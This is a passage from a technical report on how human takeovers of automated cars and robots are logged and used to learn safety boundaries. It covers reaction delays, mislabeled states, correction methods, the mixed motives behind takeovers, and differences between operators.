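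In the experiment by Mole and colleagues, reaction times were longer and more variable when the failure was milder. They also depended on whether drivers were listening for target letters at the same time. Earlier laboratory studies that the paper reviews put the response at roughly one to two seconds when the need to steer was obvious and fairly urgent. In 14.4% of the trials analysed in the new experiment, the driver had not taken over when the 15 s trial ended, so the latency is known only to have exceeded the time left after the failure. A takeover log has the same gap, because if the traffic changes and removes the danger before a slow supervisor reacts, there is no takeover and no latency to measure.

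Why a mild failure should take longer to catch follows from a simple model. Mole and colleagues describe models of braking in which the driver adds up looming over time until the total reaches a threshold. Suppose that the car approaches a stationary obstacle at a constant speed v, and that the driver starts to count when the gap is s₀. By the time the gap has shrunk to s, the total is

∫ (v/s) dt = ln(s₀/s)

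The total depends only on the ratio of the two gaps. A driver with a threshold of ln 1.5 acts when the obstacle's image has grown by half, at a gap of s₀/1.5, and so

latency = (s₀ − s₀/1.5)/v = s₀/(3v)

The driver's reaction time is one third of the initial time to collision. With 3 s to go, the driver reacts after 1 s and has 2 s left. With 6 s to go, the driver reacts after 2 s and has 4 s left. In research on planned takeovers, people given more time also respond later but still have more time left when they do. In real drivers the sum is noisy, and the threshold here is only an illustration.

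The model undermines the earlier idea of separating margin from latency by comparing speeds. If the obstacle comes into view around a bend at 90 m, the driver in the example takes over at 60 m at every speed, because the latency is inversely proportional to the approach speed. The distance lost to latency is therefore always 30 m. An analyst who assumes a constant latency in seconds would not detect it and would attribute the lost distance to the margin.

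Drivers' expectations lengthen the delay further. In one version of the model, drivers ignore the looming they expect from the controller's normal behaviour. If the controller usually starts to brake at 50 m, the approach to that point looks normal even when the controller has not detected the obstacle. The same driver would then take over at 33 m at the earliest. That is 8 m before the true edge at 20 m/s, but too late at 25 m/s, where the edge is at 39 m.

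Unlike some other experiments, *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* found no significant effect of visibility distance on reaction time. The time gap to the vehicle ahead and that vehicle's acceleration had no significant effect either. The 30 simulator drivers reacted in 3.12 s on average, with a standard deviation of 0.62 s. But they were using conditional automation, in which the car normally requests the takeover, and a request sets a starting point that does not depend on what the driver can see. The result probably has little bearing on supervisors who must spot the danger themselves.

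### Two wrong labels from one delay

Slow reactions introduce two errors into a takeover log. The recorded takeover state is closer to the obstacle than the state that prompted the driver to act, and may lie outside the safe set. The states between the two are labeled "safe" because the driver had not yet taken over. If some of them are already outside the safe set, a boundary function trained on the log learns to accept states from which no action can prevent a collision.

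Take a driver who wants to act 20 m before the true edge and has a latency of 1 s. With brakes that can slow the car at 8 m/s², the logged distance is

D = v²/16 + 20 − v

| Speed | True edge | Logged takeover | Error | State 1 s earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6.3 m | 16.3 m | 10 m early | 26.3 m |
| 20 m/s | 25 m | 25 m | none | 45 m |
| 30 m/s | 56.3 m | 46.3 m | 10 m late | 76.3 m |

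At 20 m/s, the car covers the whole margin during the delay, so the takeover falls exactly on the edge of the safe set. At 10 m/s it covers only 10 m, which leaves half the margin. At 30 m/s it covers 30 m, and full braking from 46.3 m away still ends in an impact at 12.6 m/s, about 46 km/h. In that episode, the last 10 m before the takeover are labelled safe even though the car could no longer avoid a crash.

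The errors average to zero over the three speeds. The mean takeover distance and the mean stopping distance are both 29.2 m, so a validation that compares only these means would show no bias. Fitting the correct formula, D = v²/(2a), to the three takeovers does not solve the problem either. Least squares gives an estimate of 9.2 m/s² for a. The takeover at the highest speed dominates the fit, and the resulting boundary is too close to the obstacle at every speed, by 7 m at 30 m/s.

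Even at the speed where the errors cancel on average, varying latency would scatter takeovers around the edge. With the standard deviation of 0.53 s from the Google reports, the scatter at 20 m/s would have a standard deviation of 10.6 m. Because a few reaction times are much longer than the rest, most takeovers would come a little early and a few very late.

### Moving the label back by a fixed time

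The simplest correction is to label the state from a fixed time before the takeover. If that time equals the latency, the labeled state is the one the driver responded to. With a shift of 1 s, the label lies 20 m outside the true edge at all three speeds (last column of the table above).

The shift therefore removes the latency but leaves the margin, which the delay had partly hidden, so it still does not locate the edge of the safe set. It is an improvement because the remaining error is the same at every speed and lies on the cautious side. Removing that error too requires outside knowledge of the margin and risks subtracting too much.

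The shift is accurate only if the driver's latency is known beforehand. At 30 m/s, shifting by 1 s when the true latency is 2 s leaves the label 30 m too close. Applying the meta-analysis average of 2.72 s to a driver who needs only 1 s puts the label 52 m too far back. A single shift also cannot be right for a driver who reacts to a sudden swerve in half a second and to a slow drift in four seconds.

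### ValueFormer and the unlabelled run-up

Some engineers shift the recorded takeover time and also treat the moments before it as uncertain. In *ValueFormer*, Sa, Stulov and Bhageria (2026) built a failure detector for a two-armed robot that assembles sandwiches from six ingredients while a person watches and takes over when needed. The detector uses the last 8 s of camera images and joint positions to estimate progress through the task and whether a mistake is under way.

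For the mistake output, the takeover log supplies the labels as follows:

1. Frames from 1.5 s before the takeover until 3 s after its start count as bad.
2. Frames from 5 s to 1.5 s before the takeover drop out of the training loss, because nobody knows whether the mistake had begun.
3. The other frames count as good.

Sa and colleagues treat the progress output more gently, lowering its target smoothly over the run-up, keeping it low through the first half of the takeover and raising it again by the time the human hands back control. They give these labels half weight in training from 1.5 s before the takeover until the release.

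For the braking car at 20 m/s with a takeover at 25 m, the scheme would label everything closer than 55 m bad and everything beyond 125 m safe, and leave the 70 m in between unlabeled. Leaving out that stretch keeps false "safe" labels from distorting the boundary function, but the function's shape there then depends on the learning program and on data from other episodes. The engineer needs the shortest and longest plausible delays beforehand.

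The detection results are strong. Sa and colleagues recorded 134 runs with 333 takeovers and set aside 24 runs for testing. They compared a detector trained only on mistakes marked by hand with one also trained on takeovers, with each set to raise false alarms on 5% of good frames.

| Measure | Hand-marked mistakes only | With takeover labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Chance of ranking a bad frame above a good one | 0.69 | 0.94 |
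| Mistakes flagged before the takeover | 35% | 95% |
| Median warning time | 1.2 s | 2.4 s |

Average precision measures how few false alarms a detector raises as it finds more of the bad frames, with 1 as the best score. All 48 versions trained with takeover labels, including versions with a 2 s shift and a 6 s run-up, scored higher than all 6 trained without them. The benefit therefore does not depend on the exact numbers, so the experiment cannot show whether 1.5 s is right.

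The test labels also came from takeovers. As Sa and colleagues acknowledge, the scores measure agreement with where the operator intervened, and a detector that learned the operator's habits perfectly would score well even if those habits had little to do with failure. They exempt the warning time from this caveat because it runs from the alert to the raw takeover signal. The warning time is therefore a fair measure of how far the detector anticipates the human, but it does not show that the mistake had begun when the alert sounded. The median warning time of 2.4 s falls in the stretch that training left unlabelled.

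The same work also reports that the predictions trail the true failure by several seconds, roughly half of the 8 s history, which suggests that the shift is too short. If an alert comes 4 s after the failure and 2.4 s before the takeover, the operator's delay is more than 6 s, about four times the assumed 1.5 s. This is a rough estimate, because the two figures may describe different episodes.

Sa and colleagues also used the detector to reweight the robot's training data. In one version, which ignored the robot's own frames when the detector classified them as failing, the robot completed 17 out of 20 sandwiches, up from 14. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45).

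### Spreading the blame over a range of delays

A fixed shift puts all the blame for a takeover on one moment. An older idea is to spread it. In 2009, Knox and Stone introduced TAMER, a framework in which a person trains an agent by signalling approval or disapproval while it acts. Each signal arrives late by an uncertain amount, so TAMER divides the credit among recent steps according to how probable each delay is. For a signal at time T, a step that lasted from t₁ to t₂ receives the weight

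weight = ∫ f(δ) dδ, from δ = T − t₂ to δ = T − t₁

where f is the probability density of the delay δ. A fixed shift is the special case in which the whole density sits at one value.

The same arithmetic works for takeovers. Suppose that 20% of a driver's delays are under 0.5 s, 40% are between 0.5 and 1 s, 25% are between 1 and 1.5 s, and 15% are between 1.5 and 2.5 s. After a takeover at 25 m and 20 m/s, the stretch from 25 to 35 m gets a weight of 0.20, the next 10 m gets 0.40, the next 10 m gets 0.25, and the stretch from 55 to 75 m gets 0.15. A single takeover therefore doesn't show exactly which state prompted it, but over many takeovers, the states that repeatedly fall in the likely range accumulate the most weight.

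This handles random variation better than a single shift does, but it requires knowing the whole distribution in advance. The distribution must also fit the situation. Reaction times to a sudden event may follow a stable pattern, but the delay before an unprompted takeover depends on how visible the danger is. Using a distribution measured on sudden failures would therefore assign blame to the wrong part of a slow drift. Even with the right distribution, the blame centers on the state that prompted the driver to act, which includes the margin.

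### Asking supervisors how late they were

Zhu and colleagues obtain information about each delay from the supervisor instead of assuming it. Their method, Learning from Delayed Interventions, starts from a model of when a person takes over. Each action a in state s has a cost c*(s, a) in the supervisor's mind. The supervisor adds up the costs of the last w time steps and takes over when

Σ c*(sᵢ, aᵢ) > α

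The threshold α represents the supervisor's tolerance or inattention. An attentive supervisor has a low α and takes over after a small error, while a distracted one has a high α and lets errors accumulate, although a single grave error can still trigger an immediate takeover. The model resembles the looming model above, but it sums errors instead of visual growth.

After a takeover, or once all the data are in, the supervisor rates the threshold on a scale of four:

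1. The controller made a minor mistake, such as a small deviation.
2. It made a serious mistake that would lead to a crash within 10 steps, slowed down substantially, or missed a clear chance to complete the task.
3. Only immediate action could prevent failure.
4. The car had already crashed, or the supervisor could no longer prevent it.

The program uses these ratings to determine which stretches of driving it may compare. If stretch i ended in a takeover at threshold αᵢ, its total cost exceeded αᵢ. If stretch j had no takeover at threshold αⱼ, its total cost stayed at or below αⱼ. When αᵢ is at least as large as αⱼ, stretch i must have had the higher total cost. When αᵢ is smaller, the two stretches can't be ranked from this information, because a distracted supervisor may have tolerated a worse error than the one that alarmed an attentive supervisor. The usual scheme ignores the thresholds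 and treats every stretch without a takeover as better than every stretch that ended in one.

The program learns an estimated cost c from these comparisons. With Cᵢ and Cⱼ as the estimated totals, the probability that i is the costlier stretch is

P(i > j) = e^(Cᵢ) / (e^(Cᵢ) + e^(Cⱼ))

and the loss for each valid pair is −ln P(i > j). Training on comparisons alone worked badly, so Zhu and colleagues added a second loss. They take an action a* that the supervisor performed, add random noise ε to it, and train the cost of the altered action to equal the size of the noise:

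(c(s, a* + ε) − ‖ε‖)²

The full loss weights the comparisons against this term and adds a penalty on large parameters. In the last step, the driving policy learns to imitate the supervisor when the supervisor was in control and to keep its estimated cost low in every state. States without human action can therefore contribute to training, which matters when the supervisor stepped in too late to show how the car should have avoided trouble.

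An experiment with a simulated humanoid robot confirms that delay is harmful. A second program served as the supervisor, so the researchers could control the delay precisely. They trained HG-DAgger, a method that copies the supervisor's actions during takeovers, on data sets of equal size. The mean reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long delays.

People supervised the simulated car on a highway, at a roundabout and at an intersection. The table gives either the distance travelled, in simulator units, or the share of tasks completed, then the share of runs that ended with the car in a collision, off the road or on the wrong side of it. The last column shows the humanoid's reward after 150 delayed interventions.

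| Method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Delayed Interventions | 928; 34% | 72%; 24% | 51%; 40% | 3,863 |
| HG-DAgger | 510; 85% | 61%; 36% | 52%; 45% | 3,344 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 130; 100% | 61%; 30% | 48%; 44% | 2,433 |
| Direct comparisons by people | 513; 83% | 65%; 32% | 51%; 46% | 3,739 |
| Noise term alone | 381; 84% | 56%; 40% | 50%; 45% | 3,587 |

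The highway result is the most convincing. Expert Intervention Learning, which treats stretches without takeovers as good, drove fastest there but failed in every run, because takeovers came late and it had counted too many bad states as good. At the intersection, the new method's advantage in avoiding failures is about as large as the standard deviation of the results, and on the humanoid its advantage over direct comparisons is smaller than the standard deviation. The highway data also contained over 2,200 interventions, the most of any task, so the method may need a lot of supervision to show its advantage.

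On the highway task, the supervisors' own ratings helped reduce failures. During data collection, the researchers gave each supervisor a target level of inattention. Using this target instead of the supervisor's rating raised the failure rate from 34% to 58%, still below the best competing method's 83%. The rate was 50% without the additional unsupervised runs, in which every failure automatically received level 4, and 99% without the noise term. Averaging five learned cost functions lowered it from 34% to 28%.

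This method relies on supervisors to judge afterwards roughly how close the takeover state was to failure, so unlike the other corrections, it doesn't require a latency in seconds. Their judgement supplies the missing information for the driver with a 20 m margin and a 1 s latency. The takeover at 30 m/s ends in a crash and gets level 4, while the one at 10 m/s would get a much lower level, so the ratings distinguish the errors that cancel in the average. But the ratings come from the person whose perception caused the delay, so a supervisor who never realised how late they were would also rate the delay too low.

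The learned cost does not define a boundary either. Comparisons depend only on the difference between two totals, so adding the same amount to the cost of every step leaves them unchanged, and they cannot determine the cost at which safety ends. The noise term does set a zero, but at the supervisor's own action, and a car can depart widely from that action and still be able to stop. The ratings are similarly limited because level 2 covers both a crash within 10 steps and a car that has merely slowed down or missed its turn.

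## Takeovers made for reasons other than danger

People supervising a machine take over to get a job done as well as to prevent harm. Planned manoeuvres, such as turns and stops at lights, accounted for about 60% of Wang and Zhou's road clips. Seeing Machines' *Takeover Context Matters* (2026) summarises a 2023 study of drivers using two assistance systems, Super Cruise and Autopilot. Drivers who took over by braking at normal highway speed tended to be approaching an exit or a place where they would have to slow down anyway. Those who took over by accelerating were mostly responding to something unwanted, such as strong braking behind a slow car. A driver who wants the next exit takes over wherever that exit is, so the takeover gives no information about the edge of the safe set.

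### Three models of the trigger

Robotics researchers have written formulas for when a supervisor takes over, partly because they need simulated supervisors to test learning methods. The formulas use two quantities from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The action value Q(s, a) is the total future reward expected after action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. The state value V(s) is the total expected from state s onwards. Both measure success at the task, so danger affects them only as far as it affects the reward.

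Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, assume that people react to a gap in action value:

P(takeover) = β if Q(s, a_human) > Q(s, a_robot) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise

Here a_human is what the supervisor would do in the robot's place, and δ is the gap they tolerate. The Q in the formula may come from a better policy than the supervisor's own, since people can often spot a mistake they could not correct well. Luo and colleagues set β to about 0.95. That leaves a 5% chance of a takeover at every step where the robot is doing well, or a 64% chance of at least one takeover over 20 such steps. Their method penalises the step before each takeover, so the robot learns to avoid takeovers.

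In simulation, the method scored an average of 78 on a pen-turning task when takeovers followed this rule and 35 when they came at random moments, on a scale where 100 is a reference expert's score. On a hopping robot task, the scores were 109 and 91. Following the rule evidently helps. But random takeovers still scored 91 on the second task, so good task performance can't confirm a theory of why people take over. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may not fully represent human behaviour.

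*MILE* adds the supervisor's expectations. A person usually has to decide before seeing the robot's next action, so they compare their own preferred action a with the actions a′ that they expect from the robot:

P(takeover | s, a) = Φ(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c)

Φ is the normal distribution function from the cautious driver's formula, E is the average over the supervisor's mental model of the robot, and c is the effort of taking over. The overall probability averages this expression over the actions the supervisor might prefer, and the supervisor is more likely to prefer better actions.

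*MILE* illustrates the idea with a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop. Suppose that c = 1 and that the supervisor expects a 30% chance of a collision, which their own action would avoid. If the jar is glass and the penalty for breaking it is 10, the gap in value is 3 and the probability of a takeover is Φ(2) = 0.98. If the jar is plastic and the penalty is 1, the gap is 0.3 and the probability falls to 0.24.

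In a study with 10 people and a real robot fitting a block through a hole, this model predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds. It also beat a rule that always predicted no takeover, although people intervened only about 30–40% of the time. But the model uses only the current state, and *MILE* acknowledges that people may wait and watch before they act.

*Q-OIL* replaces the momentary comparison with progress over the last k steps:

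P(takeover) = p₁ if V(s_t) − V(s_(t−k)) < δ, and p₀ otherwise

where p₁ is normally larger than p₀. In the tasks studied, the robot receives a reward only on success, so V is roughly γⁿ, where n is the number of steps still needed and γ is a discount factor just below 1. With γ = 0.99, a robot 100 steps from its goal has a value of 0.37. After 20 steps of perfect work the value is 0.45, a gain of 0.08. A stuck robot gains nothing, and one that drops the object loses value, so the model treats outright failure as an extreme case of stalling.

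A fixed threshold suits some parts of a task better than others. When a robot is 300 steps away, 20 perfect steps raise the value by only 0.011. With δ = 0.02, the model would count the robot as stalled even though it is working as fast as it can.

### The *Q-OIL* human study

*Q-OIL* tested these ideas on eight people who already knew how to operate a robot remotely. Each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three manipulation tasks. The 24 runs contained about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 transitions, or single time steps. For each task, the researchers also trained an expert program and used its Q and V to assess the robot's behavior before each takeover.

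The robot's action had nearly the same value, relative to the best action available, in takeover states as in other states. But progress was lower before takeovers than before other states for every participant and task. In the examples that *Q-OIL* plots, the value had levelled off or fallen when the person stepped in.

The corrections are also evidence that a simple value gap doesn't explain when people take over. The human's action had a higher value than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. If people took over only when their own action was clearly better, the share should be close to 100%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the participants because it uses the expert program's values. Someone who prefers to grasp an object from the left may score badly if the program learned to grasp it from the right.

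The researchers then tested how well each model predicted takeovers on held-out data. Precision is the share of flagged states in which the person took over, and recall is the share of takeovers that the model flagged. People took over in 8.4% of states, or about 84 in every 1,000, and the random model flags states at the same rate.

| Model | Precision | Recall | States flagged | Takeovers among them |
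|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.175 | 0.606 | 290 | 51 |
| Action value | 0.114 | 0.449 | 331 | 38 |
| Random | 0.084 | 0.084 | 84 | 7 |

The progress model is clearly better, but it explains only a small part of when people take over. In 239 of its 290 flagged states, the person did not take over, and 33 of the 84 takeovers came when progress looked normal. Scoring single steps may exaggerate the false alarms, because a stall can last many steps while the takeover begins at only one. But the results may also overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers chose k and δ to give the best balance of precision and recall on human data. *Q-OIL* describes both the tuning data and the test data as held out, so the two may overlap.

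The progress model did better as a stand-in for real people. It ranked six learning methods in the same order as four human supervisors. This agreement is useful for comparing methods without recruiting people, but it does not make individual takeovers more predictable.

The study provides little evidence about safety supervision. The researchers told participants to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress, so their response to stalling partly reflects those instructions. The robot arm was also simulated, so dropping a can harmed nobody. A safety driver whose only instruction is to prevent crashes might sit through a long stall but react at once to a single bad action.

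*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) offers some independent support for the role of history. It used 876 corrections that 120 people gave to a real robot arm moving objects. One model learned values by assuming that they fall step by step before a correction. It then used the previous 10 s of values to predict the time until the person stepped in, with a smaller average error than an adaptation of *MILE*'s model. Shuffling the order of the values made predictions worse for five of the six models tested. Every run contained a correction, so the experiment tests predictions of when people intervene but cannot show whether they will.

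The relevant history can be much longer than 10 s. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people each supervise 64 attempts by a robot to put coloured shapes into matching holes. The robot's planned motions would succeed without help in either 25% or 75% of attempts. People made more unnecessary corrections to the better robot and withheld necessary ones from the worse robot, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Whether a person takes over during a given motion towards a given hole can therefore depend on the robot's earlier performance.

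### Unsafe labels deep inside the safe set

Suppose the automatic controller in the running example mistakes a shadow for an object and stops 100 m short of the real obstacle. After ten seconds, the driver loses patience, takes over and drives on. The takeover state has d = 100 m and v = 0, so the boundary function h = d − v²/(2a) equals 100 m. A stationary car that far from an obstacle is very safe, but the usual scheme labels the state unsafe.

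Early takeovers out of discomfort also put unsafe labels inside the safe set, but those labels at least lie on the side facing the obstacle. Stalls happen at low speed, so their labels cluster around the standstill states. If there are enough of them, the fitted set may exclude every speed below, say, 2 m/s:

learned set = {(d, v) : d ≥ v²/16 and v ≥ 2}

No control can keep the car in this set, because a car that always moves at 2 m/s or more, with no room to steer, eventually reaches the obstacle. The fit has removed the states in which a car can wait safely, so a controller that had to stay inside the set would have to keep driving towards the obstacle. No control barrier function can therefore have this set as its positive region.

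A boundary function that depends only on distance d and speed v also cannot reproduce a takeover decision that depends on history. One second after the car stops, the driver does nothing, and the state is labeled safe. Nine seconds later, the distance and speed are the same, but the driver takes over, and the state is labeled unsafe. The function must assign the same value to both moments.

A program trained on such data will estimate roughly the share of visits to a state that ended in a takeover. That share depends on how often the controller stalls there. A software update that removes false stops would therefore move the fitted boundary, even though the brakes, the road and the driver's judgement had not changed.

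### A log with mixed motives

A small example shows how much unrelated takeovers can distort an estimate. All takeovers happen at 20 m/s, where the true edge is 25 m from the obstacle. When danger prompts the takeover, the distance follows a normal distribution with a mean of 35 m and a standard deviation of 5 m. The other takeovers, for exits and the like, fall evenly between 25 m and 225 m, with a mean of 125 m. If w is the share of unrelated takeovers, then

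mean takeover distance = (1 − w) × 35 + w × 125

| Share unrelated to danger | Mean distance | Median distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35 m | 35 m |
| 20% | 53 m | 36 m |
| 40% | 71 m | 39 m |
| 60% | 89 m | 58 m |

When 40% of takeovers are unrelated to danger, the mean is 46 m from the true edge, compared with 10 m when danger prompts every takeover. The median is much less sensitive, but it also becomes unreliable once most takeovers have nothing to do with danger. At 60%, roughly the share in Wang and Zhou's clips, the median is more than twice the stopping distance. Neither statistic corrects for margin or latency, which still account for the gap between the 35 m and the edge.

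### Recording why the person took over

The most direct way to learn why a driver took over is to ask, but companies testing automated cars rarely record an informative answer. The US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) examined disengagement reports for automated driving systems (ADS) from 2022 and 2023. On average, the human driver initiated 86% of disengagements, some of them out of caution, but only 4% of reports contained a distinct description of what had happened.

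Two recent surveys of robot learning recommend fuller records. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) say logs should record each takeover's trigger, the robot's proposed and executed actions, the outcome and the purpose of the correction. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds that each transition should be labelled with who acted, why control changed and which later outcomes may count as evidence about the earlier decision. For instance, if a driver takes over from a stalled car and reaches the destination, that success should not count in favour of the car's controller.

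Recording the reason for each takeover would help even if some of the recorded reasons were wrong. Suppose that 60 of 100 takeovers are unrelated to danger and that the recorded reason is right four times out of five for both kinds of takeover. Keeping only the takeovers recorded as "danger" leaves 32 that were related to danger and 12 that were not. The mean distance falls from 89 m to 60 m and the median from 58 m to 37 m. The assumed accuracy may be too high, because people give their reasons after the event, and "I was being careful" could describe either a real threat or a vague unease.

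### Separating protection from help

Where nobody recorded the reason for a takeover, the human's actions may show it. Gao and colleagues distinguish protective withdrawals from demonstrations of how to recover the task. When a robot is washing a cup, an operator who stops the cup from falling is protecting it, but one who moves it to a better position or finishes the washing is not protecting anything.

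A driver who takes over after the car stalls will probably accelerate. Someone who chooses to drive towards an obstacle presumably believes that there is still room to stop, so the takeover state belongs in their perceived safe set and should get a positive label. Braking is harder to interpret, because the drivers in the Super Cruise and Autopilot study who braked at highway speed were often just preparing for an exit. A rule that treats all braking as protective would wrongly label them as frightened.

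### Adding recent history to the state

A trigger that depends on the last k steps becomes a function of the state alone once the state includes those steps. *MILE* did this in its simulated robot-arm tasks by including the previous three states along with the current one. Longer windows make the state much larger. *Q-OIL* tried values of k up to 32, and at k = 32 the car's state would grow from 2 numbers to 66.

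A single summary number, such as progress over the window or the time since the car last moved, adds only one input, for a total of three. The engineer can then compare takeover rates across distances and speeds at the same level of progress. If people have no reason to be impatient when the car is making good progress, the differences that remain are more likely to reflect danger. The physical safe set does not depend on the added number, so the boundary function can leave it out afterwards.

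This comparison can't be made when the car is stopped, because progress is then always zero and the log contains no patient supervisors to compare with. These cases have to be judged by physics instead, since a stopped car that has not touched the obstacle is safe.

### Fitting several motives at once

An engineer can also let the program estimate the motives. If each motive acts independently and m stands for recent progress, a simple model is

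P(takeover | s, m) = 1 − (1 − p_danger(s)) × (1 − p_stall(m)) × (1 − p_other)

The program chooses the functions that make the whole log most probable and derives the boundary from p_danger alone. The constant p_other accounts for takeovers that neither danger nor stalling explains, much like the 5% background rate in the model of Luo and colleagues.

For the example with 40% unrelated takeovers, Bayes' rule gives the probability that danger prompted a takeover at distance D:

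P(danger | D) = 0.6 f(D) / (0.6 f(D) + 0.4/200)

where f is the normal density with a mean of 35 m and a standard deviation of 5 m. The result is 96% at 35 m, 76% at 45 m and 21% at 50 m. Weighting each takeover by this probability would pull the estimate back towards 35 m.

The calculation works because the example supplies both distributions. In a real log the program must infer them, and it can separate two motives only if they occur in different circumstances. When a robot arm jams against a shelf, it is both stalled and at risk of breaking something, and any weighting of the two motives may explain the takeover equally well. Recording people's reasons for even a sample of takeovers would help settle such cases.

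The assumed shape of the danger distribution also matters. A driver who feels uneasy at a time to collision of 3 s takes over at 60 m when travelling at 20 m/s. At that distance, the model in the example puts the probability of danger at practically zero and attributes the takeover to the driver looking for an exit. This does little harm to an estimate of the true edge, which is 35 m further on, but an engineer who wants to know what the driver considers safe would lose the takeovers that show it.

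## Differences between operators and changes over time

Even among takeovers with the same motive, timing can vary by driver and by day. One driver may habitually take over early, but will still do so somewhat earlier on some occasions than on others. Collecting more takeovers from that driver averages out the variation between occasions but not the habit.

### Operator offset and occasion noise

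A hierarchical model, which describes variation at several levels at once, keeps habit and noise apart:

margin = μ + bᵢ + e

Here the margin is the logged takeover distance minus the distance of the true edge, so it already includes the loss to latency. The population mean μ is the average margin of everyone who might do the job, bᵢ is the constant offset of operator i, and e is noise that changes with every takeover. Let τ be the standard deviation of the offsets between operators and σ that of the noise within one operator. If k operators take over n times each, the standard error (the typical error) of the estimated population mean is

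√(τ²/k + σ²/(kn))

Raising n shrinks only the noise term, σ²/(kn). With τ = 8 m and σ = 4 m, the precision of a hundred takeovers depends heavily on how many people made them:

| Source of the takeovers | τ²/k | σ²/(kn) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from one operator | 64 | 0.16 | 8.0 m |
| 10 from each of ten operators | 6.4 | 0.16 | 2.6 m |
| 1 from each of 100 operators | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.9 m |

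An engineer who has only one operator's log cannot see the problem. The takeovers have a standard deviation of just 4 m, so treating them as independent gives a standard error of 4/√100 = 0.4 m, which is twenty times too small. Those hundred takeovers give about as much information about μ as 1.25 takeovers by different people.

Measuring τ requires repeated takeovers by several operators in comparable situations. The variance of the operators' means is then τ² + σ²/n, and subtracting σ²/n leaves τ². If one operator drives in the city and another on motorways, the difference between the roads is included in bᵢ.

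Wang and Zhou's road data contain about 45 takeovers per driver and 6 per drive. With the standard deviations from the example, 364 drivers would reduce the standard error to about 0.4 m. But the formula assumes a random sample of drivers, and many of these recordings came from volunteers running software based on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. People who install such software may trust automation more than most people do.

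### Measured differences between supervisors

One person's takeover timing can vary widely. In *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), two operators watched 100 videos of a robot failing at manipulation tasks. Each watched every video five times and marked when they would step in. For both operators, more than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second. For the less consistent operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 s. A car at 20 m/s travels 7 m in a third of a second and 66 m in 3.3 s.

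Replaying the same video removes differences between situations, so these numbers are a fairly clean measure of noise. They may not apply to live control, because the marks had no consequences and a viewer who has already seen the failure knows it is coming. Two operators are also too few to estimate τ.

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, showed 27 participants the same four recorded missions, in which a simulated tracked robot explored tunnels and eventually got into difficulty. Participants could step in once per mission by giving the robot a point to drive to. The 11 novices stepped in earlier, and with less varied timing, than the 11 intermediate and 5 experienced participants. Novices tended to react to obvious signs, such as the robot having stopped, while experienced participants gave it time to free itself.

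The evidence for the effect of expertise is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.006 suggests. The analysis has 96 degrees of freedom, which is the 108 trials minus the 12 combinations of group and scenario. It therefore seems to treat four trials by one person as if they came from four people, the same mistake as in the 0.4 m standard error above. Expertise also accounted for only about a tenth of the variation left after accounting for scenario. The rest is a mix of noise and differences between people in the same group, which the published analysis does not separate.

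Operators also differ in what they do after taking over. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a skilled operator needed 99 steps on average to push a T-shaped block into place with a robot arm, while an unskilled one needed 125. This matters for safety labels because an unskilled operator may fail to recover from a state that a skilled one could have saved. In another task, hanging a decorative knot on a hook, people's actions were similar while picking up the knot but diverged where the task demanded precision. If takeover timing varies in the same way, σ is largest in the difficult states, where a boundary is most likely to lie.

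Liang and colleagues cite a study in which older drivers took longer to take over than younger ones under the same conditions. The gaps between manufacturers' average takeover times reflect such differences between drivers as well as differences in cars, routes and company instructions.

### Combining several operators

Suppose five drivers supervise the braking car at 20 m/s, and their average takeover distances are 22, 31, 35, 39 and 48 m. The true edge of the safe set is at 25 m.

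| Rule | Boundary | Compared with the true edge |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five drivers | 35 m | 10 m early |
| States that all five consider safe | 48 m | 23 m early |
| States that at least one considers safe | 22 m | 3 m late |
| A separate boundary for each driver | 22 to 48 m | 3 m late to 23 m early |

A plain average of all logged takeovers gives more weight to drivers who made more of them. If the 48 m driver made 60 of 100 takeovers and the other four made 10 each, the average would be 41.5 m. Such imbalance is likely because cautious people take over more often. Averaging each driver's takeovers first and then averaging the five results gives every driver equal weight.

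Accepting only the states that every driver considers safe makes the safe set shrink as the engineer asks more drivers. With a population mean of 35 m and τ = 8 m, the most cautious of ten drivers acts at about 47 m on average, and the most cautious of a hundred at about 55 m. If the engineer instead accepts every state that any driver considers safe, the set grows with the number of drivers. The boldest of ten acts at about 23 m on average, and the boldest of a hundred at about 15 m, where a car at 20 m/s can no longer stop. A fixed percentile is more stable. The distance at which 90% of drivers would still be content is about 45 m regardless of how many take part, and adding drivers makes the estimate more precise.

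It may also be impossible to keep a system inside the set of states that everyone accepts. For example, a car heading for a post may be able to steer but not stop in time. One supervisor considers only the left route safe, and another only the right. Both accept the current state, and the car could stay within either person's set, but no control keeps it in both. The set of states that at least one person accepts avoids this conflict, provided that a car starting in any one person's set can be kept there, because the car can then stay in whichever set it already occupies. The 22 m driver's set does not meet that condition.

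A boundary per driver suits an engineer who wants to know when a particular person will step in. With few takeovers from a driver, it helps to pull the estimate towards the population mean:

estimate for driver i = w × (driver's own mean) + (1 − w) × (population mean), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n)

In the example, w is 0.8 after one takeover and 0.98 after ten, so the estimate soon depends mostly on the driver's own record. If the noise were 8 m and the offsets varied by 4 m, w would be 0.2 after one takeover and 0.71 after ten. Engineers can also fit one boundary per group of similar supervisors, such as the three groups that McPherson and colleagues found.

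### Weighting operators by reliability

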